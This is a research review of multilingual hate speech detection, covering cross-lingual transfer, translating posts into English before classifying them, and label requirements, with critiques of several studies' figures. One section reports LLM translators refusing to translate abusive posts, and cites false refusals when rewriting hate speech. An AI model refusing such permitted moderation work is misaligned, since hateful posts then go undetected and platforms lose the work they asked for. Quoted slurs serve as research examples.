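Whether the gap between languages grows when hate is rare depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts in two languages, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in the first and 10% in the second. If half of all posts are hateful, precision is 0.94 in the first language and 0.89 in the second. If only 0.29% are hateful, precision falls to 0.044 and 0.023. The gap has shrunk from five points to two, but reviewers in the second language now read an average of 44 flagged posts to find a hateful one, compared with 22 in the first.

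With stronger classifiers, the gap can also grow in points. The encoder pre-trained on Nigerian tweets led XLM-T, which was pre-trained on tweets from around the world, by 4 points of average precision on the held-out tweets and by nearly 11 on the random sample. The usual tests therefore probably understate how much the right pre-training text helps. The twofold or larger advantage of European languages in *HateDay* also suggests this, though the languages differ in their amounts of hate and their labelled data.

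Uneven detection also affects how many moderators a language needs. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hate in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. Much of that difference comes from Arabic having about nine times as many tweets. With the staffing that Twitter's new owners reported in 2023, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would be almost unmoderated.

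Published scores from different languages are hard to compare for the same reason. If the classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate were tested on data where 3% of tweets are hateful, as in AfriHate's Yorùbá data, its F1 on the hateful class would be 0.32. If 58% were hateful, as in the Tigrinya data, it would be 0.85. The Urdu tweets of Usman and colleagues, 51% of which are hateful, would also give a high score. A ranking of languages by F1 could therefore mostly reflect how much hate each dataset's collectors found. Researchers can also create imbalance between languages when they pool labelled data, which *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) tests with a training set that represents every language equally.

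Researchers could report recall and the false positive rate for each language, which do not depend on the share of hateful posts. AUC does not depend on it either, unlike precision-based measures, a contrast that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits to earlier work by Saito and Rehmsmeier. But AUC gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no platform would accept. Researchers could also remove hateful posts from the test sets with higher shares of them until every language has the same share. That would make the scores more comparable, but the remaining posts would still come from a keyword search.

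## Training in one language, testing in another: a fourteen-language study

A developer with no labelled posts in a language can train a classifier on posts in another, but must choose which one. Zahra Bokaei, Walid Magdy and Bonnie Webber of the University of Edinburgh compared the options for 14 languages in *When Does Hate Transfer?*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B on hate speech data in each language and tested every copy in all 14, giving 196 scores. They also trained on three mixtures of languages, and repeated the experiments with two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B.

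The posts come from public datasets, mostly of tweets. Where a dataset was large enough, the researchers drew about 9,000 training posts, half of them hateful. Persian had only 2,060, Korean 3,065 and Malay 3,403. About half the test posts are hateful in every language except Urdu (30%) and Spanish (63%), so the scores are easier to compare across languages than most. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, where random guessing would get about 50.

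### Same-language training and its exceptions

With Gemma-3, ten of the 14 languages did best when the training posts were in the same language. Hindi (82 against 75) and Bengali (76 against 70) did better with Urdu posts, Malay (75 against 71) with Indonesian posts, and Indonesian (79 against 75) with Arabic posts. With the stronger Gemma-4, only Bengali still did better with another language's posts (80 with Urdu, 78 with its own), while Hindi and Malay did equally well with their own posts and another language's.

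Fine-tuning on a badly chosen language can give worse results than not fine-tuning. The researchers prompted the instruction-following version of LLaMA-3-8B without giving it any examples, and it scored 79 on the Spanish test. Copies fine-tuned on English, German and Chinese posts scored 74, 68 and 42 on the same test. In 27 of the 40 language pairs that the paper lists as a representative sample, the fine-tuned copy did worse than the prompted model on the same test set. It did better in 11, nine of which were tests in Persian, Korean or Malay, where the prompted model was weakest. Fine-tuned copies would presumably beat stronger prompted LLMs in even fewer pairs.

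### Pooling fourteen languages

The table gives LLaMA's scores for four ways of training. "One language" is the baseline. "All pooled" merges the 14 training sets, about 97,000 posts. "Equal shares" takes 2,000 posts from each language. "Group" merges only languages that had transferred well to one another.

| Language | Training posts | One language | All pooled | Equal shares | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
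| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 | 92 | 91 | no group |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
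| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |

Training on pooled data from all the languages raised scores for English, French, Spanish and German by two to five points, but lowered them by 16 points each for Persian and Malay, 13 for Bengali and 12 for Hindi. Imbalance may explain the loss for Persian, whose tweets make up only 2% of the pool, but not the loss for Bengali, which has as many posts in the pool as English.

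The equal-shares run is a fairly direct test of how much Persian's share of the training data matters. It used nearly all the Persian tweets again but raised their share from 2% to 7%, and the score rose from 64 to 67. When the researchers trained on Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian together, Persian tweets were also about 7% of the data, but the score was 83. So the choice of the other languages mattered much more than the Persian share. The paper describes equal shares as producing small gains for most low-resource languages, but in its table Persian, Malay and Bengali are still 10 to 15 points below the baseline.

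The researchers suggest that the extra languages do so much harm because they weaken signals specific to each language. Conflicting labels may also contribute, since the datasets define hate differently. Training also stopped once the validation score no longer improved. If that score was an average over the pool, training may have ended before the model performed well in Persian.

### Two baselines

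The averages in the text do not match the table. According to the text, group training raised scores by 5.62 points on average, and pooling lowered them by an average of 5.43 points in the languages it hurt. The averages calculated from the table are 3.1 points for group training (over the 13 languages that have a group) and 9.7 points for pooling.

The likely reason is that the one-language column mixes two kinds of score. Its entries for Hindi (85) and Bengali (79) are the same as the scores of the copy trained on Urdu, its entry for Malay (78) is the same as the score from Indonesian, and its entry for Persian (80) is the same as the score from Arabic. Elsewhere the paper gives baselines of 80 for Hindi and 70 for Bengali. If we use those baselines, and about 71 for Persian and Malay, pooling lowers scores by 5.4 points on average and group training raises them by 5.4, close to what the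 text reports.

If this reconstruction is right, pooling lowered scores for Hindi and Bengali by 12 and 13 points compared with training on Urdu, but by only 7 and 4 points compared with training on posts in the same language. Pooling did harm even if the reconstruction is wrong, because in the Gemma tables, which use same-language baselines, it lowered scores for the same four languages by 9 to 14 points.

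### How much the groups help

The researchers formed five groups of languages whose classifiers scored high on one another's tests: Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and English, French, Spanish and German. Group training was best or tied for best in almost every language. They reported an average gain over same-language training of 2.4 points with Gemma-3 and 2.1 with Gemma-4.

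These gains are modest, and the experiment's design favours group training. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the groups using the same test scores they then used to evaluate group training. Group training also uses more posts than single-language training, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. In the four European languages, the group scored within a point of the full pool. A three-point gain in Persian is about seven of the 230 test tweets.

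To check the groups, the researchers left each language out of its group's training data and tested on it. The results look too good. The copy trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian scored 93 in Arabic, compared with 91 after training on 9,005 Arabic tweets. Training on Persian alone had given a score of 63 in Arabic, and in the Gemma-3 tests none of the three languages gave a score above 67. All four scores for this group are identical to those with the language included in training. Perhaps the left-out language was still in the training data. Until someone reruns the check, it only weakly supports the groups.

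### The "Urdu" data

For Urdu, the paper cites Rizwan and colleagues' dataset, which is in Roman Urdu. If the researchers used it as published, the score of 85 applies to posts in Latin letters, and the study has no results for Urdu script.

The labels are a bigger problem. The researchers report counting only posts labelled as hate speech as hateful and everything else as harmless. But the original dataset has just 1,621 tweets labelled as sexism or religious hate, while the study has 4,800 hateful Urdu posts. Adding the dataset's abusive and profane tweets brings the total to only 4,663. So the study's hateful Urdu posts must include ordinary insults and swearing, and at least 137 of them are repeats or come from somewhere else.

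A classifier trained on this data learns to recognise abuse in general, which would explain why the researchers found that training on Urdu worked so well for explicit slurs in Hindi and Bengali and so poorly for sarcasm. The transfer also can't come from shared letters, because the Urdu posts are in Latin letters and the paper's Hindi and Bengali examples are in their own scripts. LLaMA must have linked the languages by meaning or sound, which it could only have learned in pre-training. Gemma-3 trained on the Urdu posts scored 49 on English, no better than guessing, even though the posts share an alphabet with English.

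### What predicts transfer

To explain the pattern, the researchers calculated three measures for each of the 182 pairs of different languages. Linguistic similarity compares grammatical and other features from a public database, URIEL. Temporal overlap is the length of time that two datasets share, divided by the total time they span. The third is the difference in size,

|log N_source − log N_target|,

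where N is the number of hateful training posts. The rank correlations with the transfer score were 0.46 for similarity, 0.35 for temporal overlap and −0.19 for the difference in size. Similarity therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

All three measures have the same value in both directions, but transfer scores often differ by direction. A classifier trained on Indonesian posts scored 78 on Malay, while one trained on Malay scored 63 on Indonesian. Training on Arabic and testing on Persian gave 80, and the reverse gave 63. Malay and Persian, the weaker sources, have far fewer hateful posts, so the amount of source data probably matters. The size measure can't capture this because it has the same value whether the source or the target is larger.

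The English, French, Spanish and German collections all span 2016 to 2023, and these languages are also among the most similar, so temporal overlap may partly be a proxy for language similarity. The 182 language pairs are drawn from only 14 languages, so they are not independent observations, which makes the paper's tiny p-values misleading.

The study did not measure pre-training coverage. The European languages are both similar to one another and rich in text, so coverage may explain part of the 0.46 for similarity. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2025) reports a similar overlap in a task where a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy was higher in languages with more pre-training text, but the amount of text was also correlated with grammatical similarity.

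Topic classification provides more direct evidence on coverage. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained small classifiers on mBERT's representations and tested them across 194 languages. Average accuracy on seven topics depended on which languages were in mBERT's pre-training data.

| Languages in mBERT's pre-training | Accuracy |
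|---|---|
| Both | 68.3% |
| Only the language tested | 46.5% |
| Only the language of the labelled data | 36.1% |
| Neither | 33.2% |

Pre-training coverage of the tested language mattered more than coverage of the source language. But all 14 languages in the hate speech study are widely written, and LLaMA has probably seen some text in each. They differ in how much it saw, which nobody outside Meta can measure exactly because LLaMA-3's pre-training data is not public. Blaschke and colleagues also found that the best predictor of transfer changes with the task. Grammatical similarity was the best predictor when models labelled parts of speech, and shared three-letter sequences were the best when simple models classified topics. They didn't test hate speech, so a correlation with grammar shouldn't be taken as a general rule for choosing a source language.

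Comparing classifiers tested in the same language holds that language's pre-training coverage constant, so only the training language varies. In the published results for Persian, classifiers trained on Arabic and Indonesian scored 80 and 79, compared with 66 for Turkish, 56 for English, 50 for Spanish and 45 for German. English, Spanish and German have far more text online than Arabic or Indonesian, so having plenty of pre-training text evidently doesn't make a language a good training language for classifiers used in another.

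Pre-training coverage of the tested language may still matter a lot. Without labelled examples, Gemma-4 averaged 80 in the four European languages and 60 in the other ten. After training on a few thousand labelled posts in the same language, it averaged 95 and 85, so the gap halved. This roughly fits the idea that labels can partly replace missing pre-training, but a mismatch between the prompt and each dataset's definition of hate could produce the same pattern. Bengali also scored higher without examples (60) than Turkish (58) or Korean (55), although those languages have much more text.

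These findings may not apply to LLMs that get their examples in the prompt. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models four examples in one language and tested them in another, on seven tasks that did not include hate speech detection. Linguistic similarity did not reliably predict the scores, and examples in the tested language were the best choice in only about 24% of cases. A better predictor was how similarly the model represented translations of the same sentences in the two languages. All six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

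### Why open insults transfer and local references do not

LLaMA fine-tuned on Persian posts correctly flagged a French post meaning "You can die, filthy race". Pre-training had presumably given the French and Persian words for dying, dirt and race similar representations, so the model could easily recognise a death wish against a group in either language.

Other hateful posts can be recognised only with background knowledge. One Chinese post in the study blames the Yang family for ruining a Tang dynasty emperor's reputation, an allusion that people use to disparage women. Flagging it requires knowledge of the story, which a classifier can learn in pre-training, and of its use as an insult, which it would most easily learn from labelled posts, though not from Spanish ones. The copy trained on Spanish caught open insults to Chinese feminists but missed posts like this one, while the copy trained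 on Korean did better on both. More Chinese pre-training text might teach a classifier the story, but not necessarily how annotators view it.

The same team had studied Persian separately the year before. In *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on 8,050 posts in Arabic, Indonesian or English and tested it on Persian tweets. Its F1 on hate was 81 with Arabic, 86 with Indonesian, 57 with English, and 93 with Arabic and Indonesian together. Training on Persian itself gave only 62, but that classifier had the harder task of sorting tweets into hate, violence, vulgarity and neutral.

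English was a much better source for vulgar tweets than for hateful ones. Its F1 on vulgar tweets was 77, against 82 for Arabic. Apparently a classifier can learn to detect swearing fairly well from any language, but needs a more closely matched language to detect hate. Bokaei and colleagues attribute this to culture. Persian, Arabic and Indonesian hate often concerns religion and politics, whereas the English dataset concentrates on sexual orientation and ethnicity. Indonesian is a good test of this explanation because its grammar and alphabet are very different from Persian's, and it did best of the three source languages.

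Culture is not the only explanation, however. The targets in a dataset also depend on the keywords and events that its collectors chose, and an English dataset about religious and political quarrels might transfer to Persian much better. *When Does Hate Transfer?*, a later paper by the same researchers, uses the same Persian dataset but is more cautious. It presents shared culture as a hypothesis based on reading examples, not a measured cause.

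LLaMA caught some Persian hate speech only when its training data included labelled Persian tweets. One such tweet mocked Islam as the belief of locust-eating desert people, an old Persian insult for Arabs, and ended with the idiom "the same soup and the same bowl". LLaMA missed it after training on Arabic, Indonesian or both. An Arabic dataset presumably contains few insults that Persian speakers aim at Arabs.

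Harmless expressions can be just as specific to one language. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021), an early study of mBERT, examined hate against women and against immigrants in English, Italian and Spanish. Italians use *porca puttana*, literally "pig whore", as a general curse when something breaks. A classifier trained on English and Spanish labelled it as an attack on women. That classifier correctly classified 9 of 294 tweets with such curses, compared with 291 for a classifier trained on Italian.

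| Training language | Hate against women, Italian test | Hate against immigrants, Italian test |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 81 | 78 |
| English | 45 | 59 |
| Spanish | 34 | 68 |

Spanish is much closer to Italian than English is, but training on it gave worse results than English for hate against women and better results for hate against immigrants. mBERT had the same pre-training text in both cases, so neither coverage nor linguistic similarity can explain the reversal. When Nozza removed the curses from the data, the scores on hate against women rose to 66 with English training and 63 with Spanish. The data exaggerates this effect because its collectors had searched for such words, and 29% of the Italian test tweets contained them. Even so, a moderation system that removed every Italian post containing a common curse would be unusable.

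### When countries disagree about the same post

Transfer also fails when annotators in two countries would label the same post differently. The 14 datasets vary in how they define hate speech. The Persian definition covers attacks on people's political beliefs, social class and appearance, while the Indonesian one mentions none of these. The Turkish definition focuses on targeting, threats and incitement to violence. A classifier trained on one dataset and tested on another may be marked wrong for correctly applying the rules it learned.

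Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) measured the disagreement in *Multi3Hate*. They translated the captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers check the translations. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled every meme in their own language as hateful or not. One caption joked about being "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators considered it hateful, probably because they remembered the mass sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015.

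The majority labels of two countries agreed on 74% of memes on average. Some of the disagreement isn't cultural, since annotators within a country often disagree too, so the researchers also compared random groups of annotators from all five countries. These groups agreed 79% of the time. The average effect of country is therefore about five percentage points, but it is larger for some pairs, such as the United States and India, which agreed on 67%. On memes about transgender people, the United States and China agreed on only 42%, though this figure is probably based on about 20 memes, since the dataset covers 15 topics.

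The researchers also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between those two countries. About 85% of the explanations concerned norms, sensitivity about minorities, history, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors accounted for 5%.

These differences can be mistaken for a gap in a model's language ability. Given the English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones. The images, captions and model were the same, so the 13-point difference comes entirely from the labels. Some of it may be noise, because the Indian annotators agreed with one another slightly less than the Americans did. More Hindi pre-training text could not have removed this difference, because the memes were in English.

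When given the Hindi memes, GPT-4o still agreed more with the American labels (69.7%) than with the Indian ones (65.4%). Across five models, agreement was highest with the American labels in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input. Writing the prompt in the local language made no consistent difference, and naming the country in the prompt usually lowered agreement slightly. Bui and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a developer would need labels from Indian annotators to find out.

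## Translating posts into English before classifying them

A developer with no labelled posts in a language can also translate each post into English and give the translation to an English classifier. Only the translation system then has to handle the original language, such as Thai or Urdu. In *Translate, then Detect*, the Meta researchers compared this method with classifying the original posts in 17 languages.

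### Three kinds of classifier

The researchers used AUC to score the eight existing open classifiers in every language each one supports. In a given language, some classifiers had been trained on labelled posts from the same source as the test posts (matching data), and others only on other data. Among those trained only on other data, a small multilingual encoder fine-tuned on the Jigsaw comments was the best in most languages. For the translation method, the researchers combined five translators (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the translation model NLLB) with the four classifiers that support English.

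The table gives the best AUC for each method, with the languages in order from the most FineWeb-2 documents to the fewest.

| Language | Matching data | Other data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
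| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |

Translating posts into English beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It beat classifiers trained on matching data in only three of seven languages (Amharic, Turkish and German), but the two methods were within two points of each other in five of the seven. In languages with plenty of text, translation therefore did about as well as training on matching labelled posts.

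The comparison somewhat favours translation, because the translated score is the best of up to 20 combinations, while most languages had only one or two classifiers trained on other data. When the researchers kept one classifier and varied only the translator, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages.

The gain from translation also depended on which classifier it was compared with. In Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, the best classifier trained on other data was built on XLM-R, and translation added an average of three points. In the seven languages where the small encoder was best and scored above 0.5, the average gain was 14 points. The largest gains, 21 points each, were in Turkish and Ukrainian. The Ukrainian gain may be inflated. One of the eight classifiers seems to have been trained on the collection that the Ukrainian test posts came from, yet the paper lists no matching-data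 score for Ukrainian.

### Scores worse than guessing

In six languages, every pipeline had an AUC below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. A model's inability to understand the language cannot explain this, just as it cannot explain XLM-R's 36% accuracy on Urdu tweets. With 6,000 test posts, as in Tamil, random guessing would rarely give an AUC more than 0.015 away from 0.5, and the best of 20 combinations that guessed at random should score slightly above 0.5.

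A systematic problem must have produced these scores. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset of Indian-language comments, so the researchers may have reversed its labels when they loaded it. Alternatively, the words that lead English classifiers to flag a comment may be more common in that dataset's harmless comments than in its hateful ones. The researchers do not discuss the scores.

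In four of the 13 wins (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both classifiers were therefore worse than guessing. Leaving out all six languages strengthens the case for translation, which won in nine of the other ten.

The same problem weakens the comparison with a prompted LLM. Ordinary classifiers beat the LLM on translated text in six of seven low-resource languages. If those seven are the ones with the least text, six of them are the languages with AUCs below 0.5. Because the LLM gives only a label, the researchers had to compare accuracy, which is a poor measure when most posts are harmless. The LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the result is not good evidence about current LLMs.

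### Does translation help least where text is scarcest?

The study's main finding is that translation helps more in languages with more web text. The researchers used one English classifier for all translated posts and the small multilingual encoder for all original posts, then compared the gain in AUC from translating with the number of FineWeb-2 documents in each language. The pattern held for each of the four translators they used.

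The benefit of translation also grew with translation quality, as estimated by CometKiwi, a program that scores translations without a human reference. The benefit depended more on both factors with NLLB than with the LLM translators. If the finding holds, translation helps least in the languages that most need help, and the researchers warn that translating could widen the gap between languages.

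It is plausible that translation helps less in languages with little text, because a translator also has to learn a language from text. But the evidence is weak. The chart in *Translate, then Detect* covers 12 languages, and the six with the least text are the same six that scored below 0.5. A small gain in those languages may reflect faulty test data rather than poor translation.

The table's scores allow a rough check, though they come from the best pipelines rather than the fixed pair. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the gain is 0.42 across all 16 languages. Across the ten that scored above 0.5, it is −0.28, which is too weak to indicate a trend with so few languages. Ukrainian gained 21 points and Russian gained nine, although Russian has nearly 13 times as much text.

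Amharic, which is missing from the chart, fits the finding worst. It has by far the least text, but its translated posts had an AUC of 0.99, the highest in the study. Llama 3.1 8B translated the posts, though Meta does not list Amharic among the languages the model supports. The score may well be an error, but if it is correct, Amharic is a large exception.

The translation quality chart covers only seven languages, including Hindi. The CometKiwi scores are for translations of a separate general-purpose test set, so they do not measure how well the systems translate abuse.

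### What the gain does and does not measure

The finding bears on pre-training coverage because posts in every language go through the same English classifier. A shortage of Telugu text can still make the translations worse, even though it doesn't affect the classifier, so translating posts doesn't remove the coverage problem.

The gain is still a poor measure of how coverage affects accuracy, because it is the difference between two scores that both depend on text:

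gain = AUC(translated) − AUC(original).

More text in a language should improve both the translator, which raises the score on translated posts, and the multilingual encoder, which raises the score on the original posts. The gain from translating could therefore rise or fall. Arabic lost three points from translation because its classifier was already very good, at 0.92. Spanish and Tamil had similar gains, of three points and two, but translated Spanish posts scored 0.91 and translated Tamil posts 0.44.

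Comparing the scores themselves would be more direct, but differences between languages also reflect how hard each dataset is.

### How a translation softens an insult

In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) had GPT-3.5 translate posts about LGBTQ people into English and then classify them. One Chinese post accused shameless gay men of wanting to borrow other people's good reputation. GPT-3.5 translated the abbreviation for "gay men" as "men". The English sentence was still rude, but it no longer attacked gay men, and GPT-3.5 labelled it harmless.

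Translation can also remove the insult completely. GPT-3.5 translated *ricchione*, an Italian slur for gay men, as "rich man", apparently because it resembles *ricco*, "rich". Translation can cause false positives too. GPT-3.5 translated an Italian curse about the Madonna word for word, then labelled the result as an attack on LGBTQ people.

Some machine translation models soften offensive language even when they get the meaning right. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B does this by default. In one French post, it translated "réveil casse couille" as "a rough awakening", where the human translator had written "a pain in the ass of a wake-up". Instructions to keep the profanity helped, but sometimes made the model add swear words that weren't in the original. Scores from CometKiwi, an automatic measure of translation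 quality, barely changed with the style of the translation, so a high score does not show that insults were kept. AUC can also hide softening. If every hate score falls by a third, AUC stays the same, but a classifier with a fixed threshold misses more of the hateful posts.

In the GPT-3.5 study, translating posts into English lowered F1 in all three languages, from 0.60 to 0.54 in Italian, 0.75 to 0.68 in Chinese and 0.36 to 0.32 in mixed English and Tamil. The difference remained after fine-tuning, with a model fine-tuned on the original Italian posts scoring 0.84 and one fine-tuned on their translations scoring 0.74.

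These results seem to contradict the Meta study because the alternatives to translation were different. GPT-3.5 could handle the original posts fairly well, so translating them mostly lost information. The small encoder in the Meta study was much weaker, so translation could improve on it more. Results from other studies are also mixed. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found that translating first was best on most of its Reddit test sets, with a multilingual model close behind. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translation removed context that models need to recognise hateful memes.

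### When the translator refuses

LLMs trained to avoid harmful content sometimes refuse to translate abusive posts. Unless the pipeline checks for this, the English classifier receives the refusal instead of the post and gives it a low hate score, so the post stays up. For example, if a classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts that are translated, but the LLM refuses to translate 15% of hateful posts, overall recall falls to 68%. The refused posts are probably among the most abusive.

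In the Meta study, Llama 3.1 8B refused most often in Thai, for up to roughly 20% of posts. It refused at most about 5% of posts in eight other languages, including Hindi, Spanish and German, and about 0.3% in the remaining eight, including Telugu and Amharic. The paper describes refusals as rarer in high-resource languages, but its chart shows nearly the opposite.

More likely, the model refuses more often in languages that its safety training covered. All seven non-English languages that Meta lists as supported by Llama 3.1 are among the nine with the most refusals. A low refusal rate in Telugu may only mean that the model did not detect the abuse. The rates are approximate because a program identified the refusals. When annotators checked samples of these, all the Thai and German ones were real refusals, but only 40% of the Arabic ones were.

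The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples, which lowered the refusal rate in every language. AUC rose in 11 of the 17, mostly those with plenty of text, but fine-tuning could also make detection worse in low-resource languages.

Prompts can make refusals more frequent. In the study by Nishimwe and colleagues, the same Llama model refused up to 3% of requests without special instructions and up to 8% when told to preserve profanity, which a hate speech pipeline needs it to do. Refusals may also be more common for some targets than others. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs asked to rewrite hate speech in polite language refused disproportionately often when it targeted nationality, religion or political views.

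Newer translators may refuse fewer texts. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a safety filter blocked only ten of 17,495 texts. However, the texts were not collected as hate speech, and the blocked ones included violent insults.

If the LLM refuses to translate a post, a simple fix is to send it to a conventional translation service. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that such services typically translate unsafe text without refusing. A platform could also send refused posts to a human reviewer, since a refusal is some evidence that the post is abusive.

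### What to expect in Urdu

The 17 languages do not include Urdu, and the results for Hindi, its closest relative, are unusable. The languages with matching data are probably a better guide, because Urdu has several thousand labelled posts in its own script. Translation rarely beat classifiers trained on matching data by much, so an encoder fine-tuned on Urdu posts will probably do at least as well as translation. A developer who cannot fine-tune a classifier would probably get better results by translating Urdu posts than by using a small multilingual encoder fine-tuned only on English comments.

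The choice of translator would probably matter a lot, since Kara-Isitt and colleagues saw more label changes with NLLB than with Google Translate. A developer should therefore compare translators on labelled Urdu posts rather than rely on a general quality score.

Roman Urdu is riskier to translate because its spelling varies. The closest evidence is from *BanTH* (2024), a dataset of hate speech in Bangla written in Latin letters. LLMs generally did better when they translated the posts into English rather than Bangla, but wrong translations often led to wrong labels, especially for regional dialects and words with no direct English equivalent. Many Urdu insults are likely to cause the same problem.

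## How many labelled posts a new language needs

Fine-tuning on posts in the target language usually works at least as well as translating them, so a developer starting in a new language has to decide how many posts to label. Labelling costs money and exposes annotators to abuse. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) gave the first systematic answer in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, training 3,000 classifiers to measure how much extra labels improve performance.

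### Scores from 10 to 2,000 posts

They fine-tuned XLM-T, the Twitter-adapted version of XLM-R, on labelled posts in five languages, using 12 sample sizes and ten random samples at each size. In some runs they first fine-tuned XLM-T on 20,000 English examples. The table gives macro-F1 on held-out posts from the same dataset, first without the English stage and then with it. For the results in the table, the English examples were sentences that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers.

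| Labelled posts | Spanish | Portuguese | Italian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.48 / 0.66 | 0.42 / 0.63 | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.64 | 0.35 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
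| 50 | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
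| 1,000 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.60 |

Classifiers that are not first trained on English make most of their improvement between 50 and 200 labelled posts in the new language. Those trained on English first start with much higher scores and improve slowly. Beyond a few hundred posts, the English training makes little difference except in Hindi.

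The Hindi score without English stays at 0.47 up to 300 posts, the score a classifier would get by labelling every post harmless. Only 12% of the Hindi posts are hateful, so 300 posts contain about 37 hateful ones. Arabic scores rise sharply at 200 posts, which contain about 45 hateful ones. A Hindi sample would need roughly 370 posts to contain as many. The number of hateful examples therefore probably matters more than the total number of posts.

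Longer training on the smallest samples might also have closed part of the gap. Röttger and colleagues trained for five passes over the data in batches of 16, so a classifier given 20 posts got ten updates, while the English stage added 3,750. Mosbach and colleagues found that most of BERT's failures on small datasets disappeared with more training steps.

A classifier for a new language can start from something other than English hate speech data. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, started from models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. In five languages with few labels, this worked much better than fine-tuning directly on those labels. It beat training on English hate speech data first only where the English data was a poor match for the test posts. Hate speech data from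 another language can also be a better source than English. Persian, for example, does better with Arabic or Indonesian posts.

### More labels, worse functional tests

Röttger and colleagues also ran every classifier on Multilingual HateCheck, where calling everything harmless scores 0.23.

| Training | Spanish | Portuguese | Italian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 posts | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
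| 2,000 posts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
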